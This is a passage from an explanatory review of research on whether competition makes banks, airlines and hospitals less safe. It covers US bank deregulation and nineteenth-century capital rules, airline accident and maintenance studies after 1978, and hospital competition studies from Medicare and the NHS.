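The results also help to show which theory applied. Banks paid more to depositors, which is how competition increases risk in Hellmann and colleagues' model. Banks' interest income did not change, so the effect Boyd and de Nicoló describe, which depends on cheaper loans, is unlikely to have mattered much.

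The distinction between rivals and opportunities may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found in 1998 that banks had fewer bad loans after their states deregulated. Like most researchers at the time, they dated a state's deregulation from its first agreement. Bisetti and colleagues found that this date mainly captures new opportunities, which raised profits, rather than the arrival of competitors, which reduced them.

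States chose when to open their borders, possibly for reasons connected with the health of their banks. Bisetti and colleagues therefore looked separately at changes that the federal law imposed in 1995, and their main results held. They also randomly shuffled the opening dates 1,000 times, re-estimated the effect on interest margins, and found no effect on average.

### Towns with 6,000 people

All of these banks had deposit insurance, and Gan attributes the danger of competition to that insurance. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, tested this idea in the late nineteenth-century United States, which had no central bank and no federal deposit insurance. Most banks had a single office, so each town was a separate market.

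Founders of a national bank had to raise a fixed minimum amount of capital, which was twice as high in towns with more than 6,000 inhabitants at the latest census. A modern capital requirement, by contrast, rises with the size of the bank's assets. The minimum applied only to new banks and worked as a barrier to entry. If a town grew from 5,500 to 6,100 people between censuses, its existing banks did not have to raise more capital, but potential rivals now had to raise twice as much.

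Carlson and colleagues compared towns with populations just above and just below 6,000, a method known as a regression discontinuity design. A town of 6,100 is much like a town of 5,900, and little except the capital rule changes at exactly 6,000. Comparing all towns above the cutoff with all those below it would mislead, because a booming town attracts both banks and borrowers, as Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out. The study used the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890 and followed existing banks for ten years after each one.

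In a 2019 version of the paper, Carlson and colleagues reported that, on average, 0.25 to 0.3 fewer national banks opened per town just above the line, a substantial difference when most towns had only one or two. Lending by existing banks there grew 13 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, when average growth was about 27 percent. These banks also held more capital relative to their assets, and their failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower. That last estimate is surprisingly large given an average failure rate of 4 percent, so its direction is more credible than its exact size.

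The threat of competition seems to have been enough to make banks lend more. In towns where the number of banks did not change, existing banks still lent less once the barrier to new banks rose, and they slowed their lending soon after the census was published, before any difference in entry could have built up. The added safety had an economic downside, because towns that were harder for new banks to enter had lower farm output per person and, after 1880, less capital invested in manufacturing.

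Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original results in *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*. They found them mostly stable, but sometimes sensitive to which towns they included and which other factors they adjusted for. The original study is still strong evidence that competition can make banks riskier even when there is no deposit insurance, as Hellmann and colleagues' theory implies.

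### Evidence that competition made banks safer

Other researchers have found that greater competition makes banks more stable. Among them is Martin Goetz, who also studied the removal of barriers between American states in *Competition and bank stability* (2018).

Akins and colleagues studied which banks survived the financial crisis that began in 2007. The barriers to interstate banking had disappeared long before, so they compared banks in states where a few institutions held most of the deposits with banks in states where deposits were spread among many. Their sample covered 7,351 commercial banks, of which 264 failed between 2008 and 2010.

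Banks that faced more competition failed less often. The odds of failure were about 20 percent lower where the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, was 830 points lower (one standard deviation in the sample). For a bank with the average 3.6 percent chance of failing, that would lower the chance to about 2.9 percent. Banks in competitive states also received fewer formal orders from regulators to correct serious weaknesses.

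Before the crisis, banks in competitive states paid more for deposits and charged less for loans, as both sets of theories predict. Their assets were less risky, but they held less capital and cash. A researcher who looked only at capital would have concluded that competition made them more fragile.

One explanation is mortgage lending. In competitive states, banks rejected more mortgage applications, especially from people who wanted to borrow a lot relative to their income. House prices then rose and fell less in those states. Where the five largest banks held 10 percentage points more of the deposits, prices rose about 9 points more between 2001 and 2006 and fell about 2 points more between 2007 and 2010. This suggests that the banks themselves, and not only their borrowers, were less careful when they had fewer rivals, which differs slightly from Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism.

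But concentrated states also differed from competitive ones in other ways. Iowa's concentration index was 280 and Nevada's was 1,810. None of Iowa's 370 banks failed, while 8 of Nevada's 27 did. House prices, though, fell by 47 percent in Nevada, the steepest fall in the country, and rose slightly in Iowa. Akins and colleagues believe Nevada's large banks inflated its property market, but the state's rapid growth might have produced a boom and a crash under any banking system. The paper's main estimates for failures adjust for each bank's size, loans, deposits and regulator, but not for the local economy, so the second explanation is hard to rule out without a natural experiment.

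### Comparisons between countries

International studies face the same difficulty on a larger scale, and they also disagree with one another. Barrell and Karim's *Banking concentration and financial crises* studied 19 countries and found fewer crises in those with more concentrated banking. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine had reached a similar conclusion in 2006. In 2009, Klaus Schaeck, Martin Cihák and Simon Wolfe found fewer crises in countries with more competitive banking, which they measured by how far banks pass on changes in their costs to customers.

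These findings can both be true, because the few large banks in a concentrated market can still compete fiercely. But neither finding is secure. Other economists re-estimated the relation between competition and crises with the cost-based measure and found a small effect that was never statistically significant at the usual level. Their results for concentration changed with the method they used.

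The effect of competition may also vary between countries. Beck, Olivier De Jonghe and Glenn Schepens (2013) found that banks with more market power tended to take less risk, but much more so in some countries than in others. Competition increased fragility more in countries with generous deposit insurance, tighter limits on banks' activities, and better systems for sharing information about borrowers.

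The first of these fits the charter-value theory. The second is plausibly because a bank confined to lending cannot replace lost profits with other income. The third is more surprising, since information about borrowers should help banks avoid bad loans, but sharing it also lets rivals bid for a bank's reliable customers. A bank that alone knows who those customers are can earn a good profit from them, so competition destroys more of its charter value when rivals can look up the same records.

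### The average of 598 estimates

In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016), Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies. Researchers had measured competition and stability in many ways, so Zigraiova and Havranek converted every estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together when other factors are held constant. The average correlation between competition and stability was close to zero.

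Zigraiova and Havranek also tested for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favour some results over others. Estimates from small samples vary more by chance, but they should scatter evenly on both sides of the estimates from large samples. If estimates are missing from one side, some results have probably gone unpublished. They found moderate bias, and after correcting for it they still found little relation between competition and stability.

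A later replication confirmed this main result, including in a set of 35 studies that the original had not covered. It gave less support to the original's explanation of why results differ between studies, because the study features that appeared to drive the results changed with the data coding and statistical method.

### Why natural experiments and averages can differ

An average near zero could mean that competition hardly matters or that most studies measure it badly. Jiang and colleagues tried two cruder measures, similar to those in much of the older literature, and found no significant effect on the same banks for which their finer measure showed a sharp rise in risk. Combining many such crude estimates makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the measurement problem.

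Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose an increase in competition causes 2 more failures per 100 banks in countries with generous deposit insurance and prevents 2 per 100 in countries without it. If half the estimates come from each group, their average is zero, even though competition affects bank failures in every country. The same could happen if the relationship between competition and bank failures is U-shaped, as Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model predicts, and the studies cover markets on both sides of the lowest point.

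Natural experiments have limits. They measure the effect on particular banks, such as those in towns of about 6,000 people, and most of the good ones come from the United States. They also measure the effect of a change in competition, which may differ from the long-run effect. Akins and colleagues argue that deregulation may cause temporary instability, as untested banks enter and established ones struggle, even if a competitive market is safer in the long run. The nineteenth-century evidence counts somewhat against this, because the difference in failures there covers a full decade.

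Finally, both studies could be right because they examine different kinds of competition. When American states let in banks from other states, banks' profits fell because they paid more for deposits, but borrowers gained little because banks earned no less interest. In the states that Akins and colleagues classed as competitive in 2006, borrowers also paid lower rates, which could have made their loans safer.

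## Did airline deregulation make flying less safe?

Congress removed airlines' protections from competition a few years before American states began to admit outside banks. The main concern was passenger safety, rather than the survival of firms as in banking. Accident rates were much lower after deregulation than before, and most studies find no sign that competition raised them. However, airlines with poor finances, especially smaller ones, seem to have had more accidents.

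### What Congress changed

The federal government took control of airline fares, routes and safety standards in 1938, as Navasarkian (2022) describes in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*. After a series of accidents in the mid-1930s, the airlines' trade association had lobbied for regulation, arguing that unfair competition endangered the public. For the next forty years, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided what airlines could charge and where they could fly.

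In the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, Congress left "the quality, variety, and price of air services" to the market. A new airline still had to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide a service, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, but it no longer had to prove that the public needed the service. Existing airlines could add one route a year without review by the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). The remaining controls on fares and routes soon ended, and the CAB closed in 1985.

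Deregulation left the safety rules in place, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify and inspect airlines, pilots and aircraft. McKenzie (1991) wrote in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, an article in favour of the reform, that "safety was never deregulated." The American experience therefore shows what happens when firms become free to compete on price while a regulator still enforces minimum safety standards.

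In theory, deregulation could have made flying either safer or more dangerous. While the CAB fixed fares, competition should have raised quality, but passengers notice meals and timetables more easily than maintenance. McKenzie suggests that regulated airlines may have sacrificed a little safety to pay for better meals and films. Alfred Kahn, the economist who led deregulation, thought regulation had made airlines provide too much quality. If that included safety, some passengers would have preferred a slightly riskier flight at a much lower fare.

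### Accidents before and after 1978

The Act applied to the whole country at once, so researchers could not compare deregulated airlines with similar regulated ones. Instead, they asked whether accidents fell as fast as the earlier trend predicted. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) did this for large American airlines, using accidents per million departures because most accidents happen during take-off or landing. Accident rates after 1978 were close to those predicted by the 1955 to 1977 trend, and statistical tests found no significant effect of deregulation. From 1987 to 1990, rates were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to tell whether this was chance.

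Other comparisons also found no sign that flying had become less safe. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) found that the accident rate of large jet airlines was 36 percent lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated in 1989 that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight had fallen from 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 7.4 million. McKenzie and William Shughart had expected deregulation to increase deaths, but found no evidence that it had in data from 1972 to 1986.

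Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, repeated Rose's regression with data up to 1996 and again found no effect. But when Savage extended the 1960–78 trend forward, the actual accident rate was well above it, because the rate had stopped falling in about 1980. Deaths per passenger mile did continue to fall until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s, partly because the average journey grew from 825 to 990 miles. That change alone would reduce deaths per mile by 17 percent if each flight were as dangerous as before.

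Savage attributes the levelling off to technology. Jets and better air traffic control had brought rapid gains in the 1960s and 1970s, and nothing comparable followed. The same Boeing 727s and DC-9s that flew in 1980 still formed the core of the domestic fleet in 1996. Savage thinks that even richer airlines would have kept such successful aircraft in service, particularly as fuel was becoming cheaper. The trends make a large increase in accidents very unlikely, but they cannot rule out that competition slowed the improvement somewhat, because nobody can observe what a regulated industry would have done.

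The causes of accidents are a better test. If airlines were saving money on maintenance, equipment failures should have become more common relative to other accidents. *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1987) used the official summary of each accident to classify it by the event that began it. The table gives accidents per million departures for the established jet airlines.

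| Main cause | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Seatbelt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| All causes | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Equipment failures fell by more than any other cause listed here, whereas neglected maintenance would have increased them. Better aircraft could explain some of the drop, since Oster and Zorn did not try to separate failures due to poor maintenance from those that no mechanic could have prevented.

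A 1993 doctoral thesis used a similar idea but reached a different conclusion. It separated accidents and incidents that airlines could have prevented from those they could not, and found that the preventable ones were more frequent after deregulation than their trend over time would predict. The difference was small but statistically significant.

The thesis probably reached a different result because it used incidents and relied on a trend over time. An incident is a hazardous event that causes no serious injury or major damage, and the number recorded depends heavily on who reports them. From 1968 to 1971, for example, the government promised not to penalise pilots who reported near collisions. When it withdrew the promise, according to McKenzie, reports fell from 1,350 to 231 in one year. The trend is also hard to interpret, because an accident rate that levels off as technology matures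 can look like harm from deregulation. The thesis casts some doubt on the reassuring studies but does not outweigh them.

### New airlines

Industry-wide averages could conceal a problem among the airlines that deregulation let in. The number of airlines flying large jets rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. Barnett and Higgins found that passengers on 19 new jet airlines faced a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight between 1979 and 1986, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. Together with the overall risk of 1 in 7.4 million, these figures imply that the new airlines flew about 5 percent of flights but accounted for about 40 percent of the risk.

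Barnett and Higgins concluded that deregulation had made flying about 60 percent more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. McKenzie objected that this assumes the established airlines would have been exactly as safe without deregulation. Those airlines flew more because of deregulation, and more experienced airlines tend to have fewer fatal accidents. The CAB might also have admitted some new airlines if it had not been abolished.

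The bigger weakness is that there were so few crashes. Sixteen of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths, and the other three had one fatal accident each. Oster and Zorn calculated that a group with the established airlines' record would have had about one fatal accident, so one crash more or less would change the comparison a lot. One of the airlines counted as new, World Airways, had long flown the same type of aircraft on charter flights. Studies that counted all accidents, which are far more common than fatal ones, generally found no significant difference between new and established airlines. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found weak evidence that new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance.

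The next generation of new airlines looked worse, with 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures between 1991 and 1995, compared with 5.1 for established airlines, according to Savage. One of them, ValuJet, suspended operations in 1996 after a DC-9 caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami, amid reports of poor maintenance. But Savage did not adjust for differences in routes or aircraft, and pilots at the new airlines broke fewer flying rules per departure. Inexperience may add to an airline's risk, but the evidence does not show how much of that added risk comes from competition.

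### Small planes and cars

Deregulation also changed the type of aircraft many people flew in. The CAB had made large airlines serve small towns at a loss. Once those airlines could leave, commuter airlines with small propeller planes often replaced them. Between 1979 and 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for the large established airlines, called trunk carriers.

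That comparison exaggerates the danger. The 20 largest commuter airlines, which took over most of the routes, had only 0.67 deaths per million boardings. Their flights also made fewer stops, so a trip from one of these towns involved 1.30 take-offs on average, compared with 1.59 by jet. Multiplying deaths per boarding by take-offs per trip gives a risk of 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths per million trips by jet and 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 by commuter plane. The passenger's risk therefore rose by less than half, whereas the first figures suggested it had more than tripled.

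The commuter airlines were also becoming much safer. In 1978, the FAA imposed stricter rules on their training, maintenance and equipment, and their death rate then fell by more than half. The rate hardly changed at the 20 largest commuter airlines, which Oster and Zorn suggest had already been following many of the new rules. Savage gives more of the credit to the larger turboprop planes that airlines bought as traffic grew. Commuter airlines gained the freedom to compete in the same year that the stricter rules arrived, so their record cannot show what deregulation would have done without those rules.

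Cheaper flights also led some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is far more dangerous. Estimates of the lives saved on the roads vary widely. McKenzie and John Warner estimated about 1,700 a year, but Rose found this implausible because it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. Using the FAA's more cautious assumptions, McKenzie estimated 27. Savage prefers an estimate of 200 to 300, based on a model of how car travel responds to air fares and the number of flights.

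Against this, Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional deaths a year in the air, through new airlines, financial strain and the use of commuter planes. These are rough calculations, but the road figure is so much larger that deregulation probably saved lives overall. The comparison is little evidence of whether competition made airlines careful, but it does mean that a safety rule expensive enough to push passengers back into their cars could cause more deaths than it prevents.

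### Engines overhauled less often

Accidents are so rare that an airline could neglect maintenance for years without having one. *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) therefore examines maintenance directly. The engine manufacturer Pratt & Whitney supplied complete histories of 42 jet engines operated by seven airlines. The histories show when each engine went to the workshop and when it shut down in flight.

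After deregulation, airlines ran their engines for significantly more hours between major overhauls, even when Kennet adjusted for other factors that affect this interval. Kennet then used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, and found that engines had not become more likely to shut down in flight.

The likely explanation is that airlines overhauled their engines more often than safety required before deregulation. In *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (1994), Kennet modelled an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the risk of engine failure. The model fits the engine histories from after deregulation but not those from before. Airlines apparently began to consider maintenance costs more carefully once they had to compete on price, and found savings that did no detectable harm.

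However, the study is small. In-flight shutdowns are uncommon, so 42 engines might not reveal a modest increase, and seven airlines cannot represent an industry with well over a hundred. Maintenance work was also shifting from the largest airlines, known as trunk carriers, to smaller ones. *The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics* estimates that 5,000 to 7,000 jobs moved this way.

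Kennet's result shows why a cut in safety spending does not prove that safety has fallen. Moses and Savage similarly note that accidents did not increase after deregulation, even though pilots reported more postponed repairs and had less experience on average because airlines were hiring quickly. Newer jets needed less maintenance, and some of the earlier spending may have been wasteful.

### Airlines short of money

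A fall in profits could leave an airline without enough cash for training and repairs, or leave its owners with little to lose from a crash. But Moses and Savage note that the owners of a failing airline still have a reason to prevent crashes, because another airline usually buys it and a crash would lower the price.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the relation with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. The measure of profit was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, because a crash reduces profits in the year it happens and could create a false link. The model was

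expected accidents = departures × exp(−0.969 × margin + other factors)

The other factors included flight length, the airline's experience, the share of its flights that were international, and the industry's average accident rate each year. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher would have about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 at the rates of the early 1980s.

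The estimate is imprecise and only just significant at the 10 percent level. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. Differences between airlines, such as better management that might make some both more profitable and safer, cannot explain why the same airline had more accidents after less profitable years.

The link between lower profit margins and more accidents was strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, where a margin 5 points lower went with roughly 11 to 15 percent more accidents. At the largest airlines, profit had no clear effect. The accident data are too sparse to prove that this difference between small and large airlines is real, but the incident data for 1981–86 show it clearly. Each additional point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines but slightly more at large ones,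 possibly because safety-conscious airlines report a larger share of their incidents.

Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Even the smaller airlines in Rose's sample were substantial companies. Commuter airlines, which might be the most sensitive to financial pressure, did not publish accounts reliable enough to include.

About three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. Savage suggests that the result may partly reflect profitable airlines buying safer new jets earlier than others in the 1960s and 1970s. In that case, money improved safety, but poorer airlines were not necessarily cutting corners. A 1986 survey by the pilots' union offers more direct evidence of corner-cutting. Ten percent of pilots said that their employers frequently pressed them to fly with broken equipment that the rules required to be working,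 and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. The union had an interest in the answer, but pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to believe that deregulation had harmed safety, and much more likely to say that maintenance had got worse.

Other researchers have measured financial strain differently. In 2004, Vijay Singal and Gregory Noronha used airlines' bond ratings, which reflect how likely a company is to repay its debts, and reached a conclusion similar to Rose's. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues examined how an airline's debts affect its safety choices in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (1997). They argued that managers have some freedom to economise on safety because accidents are rare and cost the airline much less than they cost society.

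The evidence on profitability is mixed. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports some evidence that profitability and growth in the load factor, the share of seats filled, affect accidents, but no effect when profitability and accidents are tested on their own. Devra Golbe's earlier study of 11 trunk carriers in the 1960s also found no effect. If profit matters mainly at smaller airlines, studies of the largest ones would probably miss the effect. The relation may also not be linear. Peter Madsen found in 2013 that airlines close to their profit targets had more accidents than those far above or far below them, as one would expect if managers cut spending when a small saving would let them meet the target.

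Bad management might cause both low profits and accidents, so a link between the two wouldn't show that financial pressure makes flying less safe. Fuel prices are a better test because airlines rarely control them. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) examined monthly accidents and serious incidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents, or almost one more every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market had effects in the same direction.

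Stamolampros also tested how this might happen. Airlines broke more workplace safety rules per inspection after fuel prices rose, and months with more violations had more accidents. Employees' job satisfaction, measured from online reviews, had no significant effect. This suggests that managers' decisions mattered more than stress among staff. However, workplace violations are an indirect measure of how safely an airline flies, and the reviews covered only 80 months. The fuel result is also fragile because it appears only with a delay of exactly three months.

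None of this shows that competition caused the financial strain. Rose noted that the results can't count for or against deregulation without an estimate of how it changed profits. According to McKenzie, regulated airlines had already spent much of their potential profit competing on service, and several studies found that deregulation made the industry more profitable. But the CAB had often helped airlines in financial trouble, and without it bankruptcy became a real threat. Stamolampros is one of the few to test the effect of competition directly, using monthly data on market concentration. Accidents were less frequent when fewer airlines dominated the market, but the effect was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

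### What a crash costs an airline

Market forces could protect passengers if a crash cost an airline enough business. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell an average of 1.3 percent on the next trading day. Over two days, the loss averaged 1.5 percent, or $12 million in 1990 prices.

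They also estimated how many passengers stayed away. Before deregulation, a crash had virtually no effect on demand. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airline involved lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic over four months, though this estimate was at best marginally significant. Passengers may have reacted more after deregulation because they had more airlines to choose from, but 13 crashes are too few to establish that. The estimate also doesn't fit well with shareholders' reactions, since Rose calculates that the lost traffic implies over $100 million in lost revenue per accident, far more than shareholders seemed to expect.

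Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) compared 34 crashes caused by pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After a pilot-error crash, the airline's shares lost an average of about 2.3 percent of their value, or $31 million, in two days. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of the airline's losses, and damage to its reputation could explain the rest. The average fall after the other crashes was about half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only the airlines at fault. Rose is more cautious because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

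Even the larger figure gives an airline little reason to spend more on safety. In the mid-1990s, large airlines had about 0.34 fatal accidents per million departures. At $31 million each, shareholders' expected loss was about $11 per departure, so halving the risk would have been worth only about $5 per departure to them. The loss from passengers' deaths was much larger. At 17.7 deaths per million departures and $4 million per life, a value Savage uses, it was $71 per departure. Airlines pay for part of this loss through their regular insurance premiums, but premiums encourage an airline to be safer only if they depend on its own safety. Moses and Savage say premiums usually depend on the whole industry's record.

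A small reaction to an accident does not prove that passengers would tolerate a dangerous airline. They know that even a careful airline can have a crash, so they may learn little from one accident. Rose points out that the reaction would also be small if passengers punished negligence so severely that no airline risked it, or if they could not tell which airlines were safe. Bookings after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989 suggest that passengers' attention fades quickly. In the first two weeks, one in three travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10 percent of their earlier level.

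### How flying became safer while some airlines took more risk

Financial trouble can make particular airlines less safe without visibly changing the national accident rate. In the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection operated about 12 percent of departures. Savage assumed, from Rose's estimates, that their accident rate was 14.8 percent higher than normal, which would raise the national rate by only 1.8 percent (0.12 × 14.8). Improvements in aircraft and training, which helped financially strong and weak airlines alike, had cut the accident rate by more than half between the 1970s and the early 1980s, and a 1.8 percent increase would not be visible against a change that large.

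The harm may also be delayed. An airline that runs short of money still has the experienced pilots, modern aircraft and well-stocked workshops it paid for in better years, so it can cut training and maintenance for some time before accidents increase. By then it may have gone bankrupt or been bought. Savage thinks the United States was lucky to avoid a major crash at one of its failing airlines in the early 1980s.

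Government inspection was weakest in those same years. The FAA had to certify dozens of new airlines and re-examine thousands of small operators under the 1978 safety rules, but its staff kept shrinking until 1984. The number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. An FAA official later admitted that routine inspections had been "mostly left undone". Official investigators partly blamed poor oversight for the crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington in 1982 and for several commuter accidents in 1985.

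Moses and Savage therefore distinguish the effect of competition from the effect of a government deregulating an industry without hiring more inspectors as it grows. They suggest that the two tend to occur together because governments that favour deregulation also tend to favour lower public spending. The inspection problems continued after the first wave of new airlines. By 1996, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had published 31 reports critical of the FAA's inspections in just over a decade.

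Rose's results suggest sending more inspectors to smaller airlines whose profits are falling. Stamolampros would increase inspections across the industry when fuel prices rise, and would consider requiring airlines to fix the price of some of their fuel in advance.

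## Does competition between hospitals save lives or cost them?

Researchers can compare fixed and negotiated prices in the same years for hospitals, but not for airlines. Public insurers often set the price of a treatment in advance while private insurers bargain over it, and England has tried both systems. Most studies of fixed-price competition find that it saves the lives of heart attack patients. The results for negotiated prices are mixed, and some English evidence on planned operations suggests that competition can lower quality even when the price is fixed.

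### What an extra patient is worth

Under fixed-price competition, hospitals compete for patients only on quality. An improvement pays for itself if

margin per patient × extra patients > cost of the improvement

The margin is the price minus the cost of treating one more patient. Suppose a hospital could improve its care by spending $20,000 a year on extra nurses.

| Situation | Margin | Extra patients | Gain from extra patients | Worth $20,000? |
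|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, distant rivals | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 | No |
| Fixed price, close rivals | $1,000 | 50 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Price competition, close rivals | $300 | 50 | $15,000 | No |
| Fixed price below cost, close rivals | −$200 | 50 | −$10,000 | No |

Close rivals make the improvement worthwhile because more patients can choose between hospitals and respond to better care. But if the hospital also has to compete on price and its margin falls to $300 per patient, it would need 67 extra patients to cover the cost.

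In the last row, the hospital loses money on every patient. If it already employed the extra nurses, it could save $20,000 by dismissing them and another $10,000 because 50 unprofitable patients would leave. If its rivals were far away, only 10 patients would leave, and the second saving would be $2,000. When the fixed price is below cost, competition therefore strengthens the incentive to cut quality.

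Gaynor and Town (2011), in *Competition in Health Care Markets*, derive a general version of this rule:

z = (p − c)(η₁ + η₂)q ÷ k

Here z is quality, p is the fixed price, c is the cost of treating one more patient, q is the number of patients, and k is the cost of raising quality by one unit. When the hospital's quality rises by 1 percent, its share of the market rises by η₁ percent and the total number of patients in the market by η₂ percent. More rivals mean a higher η₁. A regulator can also raise quality by paying a higher price.

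Most hospitals are public or non-profit, and many of their managers care about quality for its own sake. In Gaynor and Town's model, this works like a lower cost of quality. If the managers in the example valued the better care at $15,000, they would need only $5,000 from extra patients and would hire the nurses even if rival hospitals were far away. Such hospitals provide better care at any level of competition, but more competition still raises quality if the margin is positive.

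A 1954 model by Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner implies that when hospitals set their own prices, the ratio of quality to price depends on how strongly customers respond to each. If competition doubled patients' response to quality and tripled insurers' response to price, the ratio would fall by a third. If competition mainly strengthened the response to quality, the ratio would rise.

### Heart attacks under Medicare

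Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65, pays hospitals fixed prices. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied nearly all urban and suburban Medicare patients who had a new heart attack in 1985, 1988, 1991 or 1994. They compared each postal area with itself in other years, as nearby hospitals opened, closed or merged, and used travel distances as an instrument for market concentration.

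From 1991 on, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive quarter. The difference equals 4.4 percent of the average death rate, or more than 2,000 deaths, as Gaynor and Town estimate. Treatment in the least competitive areas also cost 8 percent more. Spending could differ despite the fixed prices because Medicare pays more for some intensive treatments, such as bypass surgery, than for simpler care.

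In the 1980s, competition raised spending, and estimates of its effect on deaths were mostly too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Economists had warned of a "medical arms race" in which hospitals attract well-insured patients with expensive equipment that does little for their health. Kessler and McClellan partly attribute the more favourable later results to the growth of health maintenance organisations (HMOs), private insurers that bargain with hospitals and restrict which ones their members can use. Competition reduced spending and deaths in states where HMOs had many members. Hospitals that had learned to treat private patients at lower cost may have done the same for Medicare patients.

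The older method draws a circle around each hospital and counts the rivals inside. Applied to the same patients, it implied instead that competition still raised spending in the 1990s. Good hospitals attract patients from farther away, so their circles are larger and they seem to have more rivals. They also attract patients who are more expensive to treat, so competition appears to raise spending.

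The study leaves out Medicare's price, which is a weakness because that price differs between places and over time and should affect quality. Yu-Chu Shen included it in a 2003 study of most American hospitals outside rural areas. Heart attack deaths fell where Medicare's price rose. Between 1990 and 1994, this effect was stronger at hospitals with at least five others within 15 miles. The formula predicts this, because a higher margin matters more when better care attracts more patients. But between 1985 and 1990, nearby rivals made no significant difference.

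### The English reform of 2006

Until the mid-2000s, most patients of England's National Health Service (NHS) had to use their local hospital. From January 2006, doctors had to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of five hospitals. The government paid a fixed national price for each procedure, so a hospital that lost patients also lost money. Managers who ran a surplus could earn more independence, and those who did badly risked losing their jobs.

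The reform applied to the whole country but made little difference to people with only one hospital within reach. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, therefore compared areas with more and less potential competition before and after mid-2006. Until then, heart attack deaths had followed similar trends in both. Afterwards, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation increase in competition. The average death rate from 2002 to 2008 was 13.82 percent. Over two years, that would mean about 6 fewer deaths per 1,000 heart attacks.

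Competitive areas are mostly cities, so anything that improved urban hospitals at the same time could produce this result. NHS spending was rising quickly, and the government had recently put heavy pressure on hospitals to shorten waiting times. Cooper and colleagues argue that these policies affected the whole country equally. To isolate differences in competition, they also used the distances from each family doctor to the four nearest hospitals, which are largely a historical accident. They checked that population density did not explain the result.

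*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used a similar design and also found that competition saved lives, without raising costs. In an earlier version of the paper, deaths from all causes also fell faster where hospitals had more competition, though the effect was smaller than for heart attacks. This suggests that hospitals didn't simply move resources to heart patients from everyone else, which should have raised deaths from other causes.

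Competition can raise quality only if patients or their doctors notice differences in quality. Two members of that team, Martin Gaynor and Carol Propper, tested this with Stephan Seiler by looking at where people had heart bypass surgery. After the reform, a hospital whose death rate was 20 percent higher could expect to lose about 6 percent of its bypass patients. The response had been significantly weaker before the reform, when doctors did not have to offer patients a choice of hospital. The sickest patients responded most. In *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, the three economists conclude that the reform saved bypass patients' lives.

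According to a commentary from the Health Foundation, a British charity, the analysis in the English studies was as rigorous as possible, but the evidence was limited because it came from routine administrative records. Such records show whether a patient died, but contain much less information about how ill the patient was on arrival.

### Patients who do not choose

People having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital. In the United States, about half arrive by ambulance, and the English reform let patients choose only for planned treatment. Allyson Pollock and other critics of the English studies therefore argued in 2011 that patient choice could not plausibly explain the fall in heart attack deaths.

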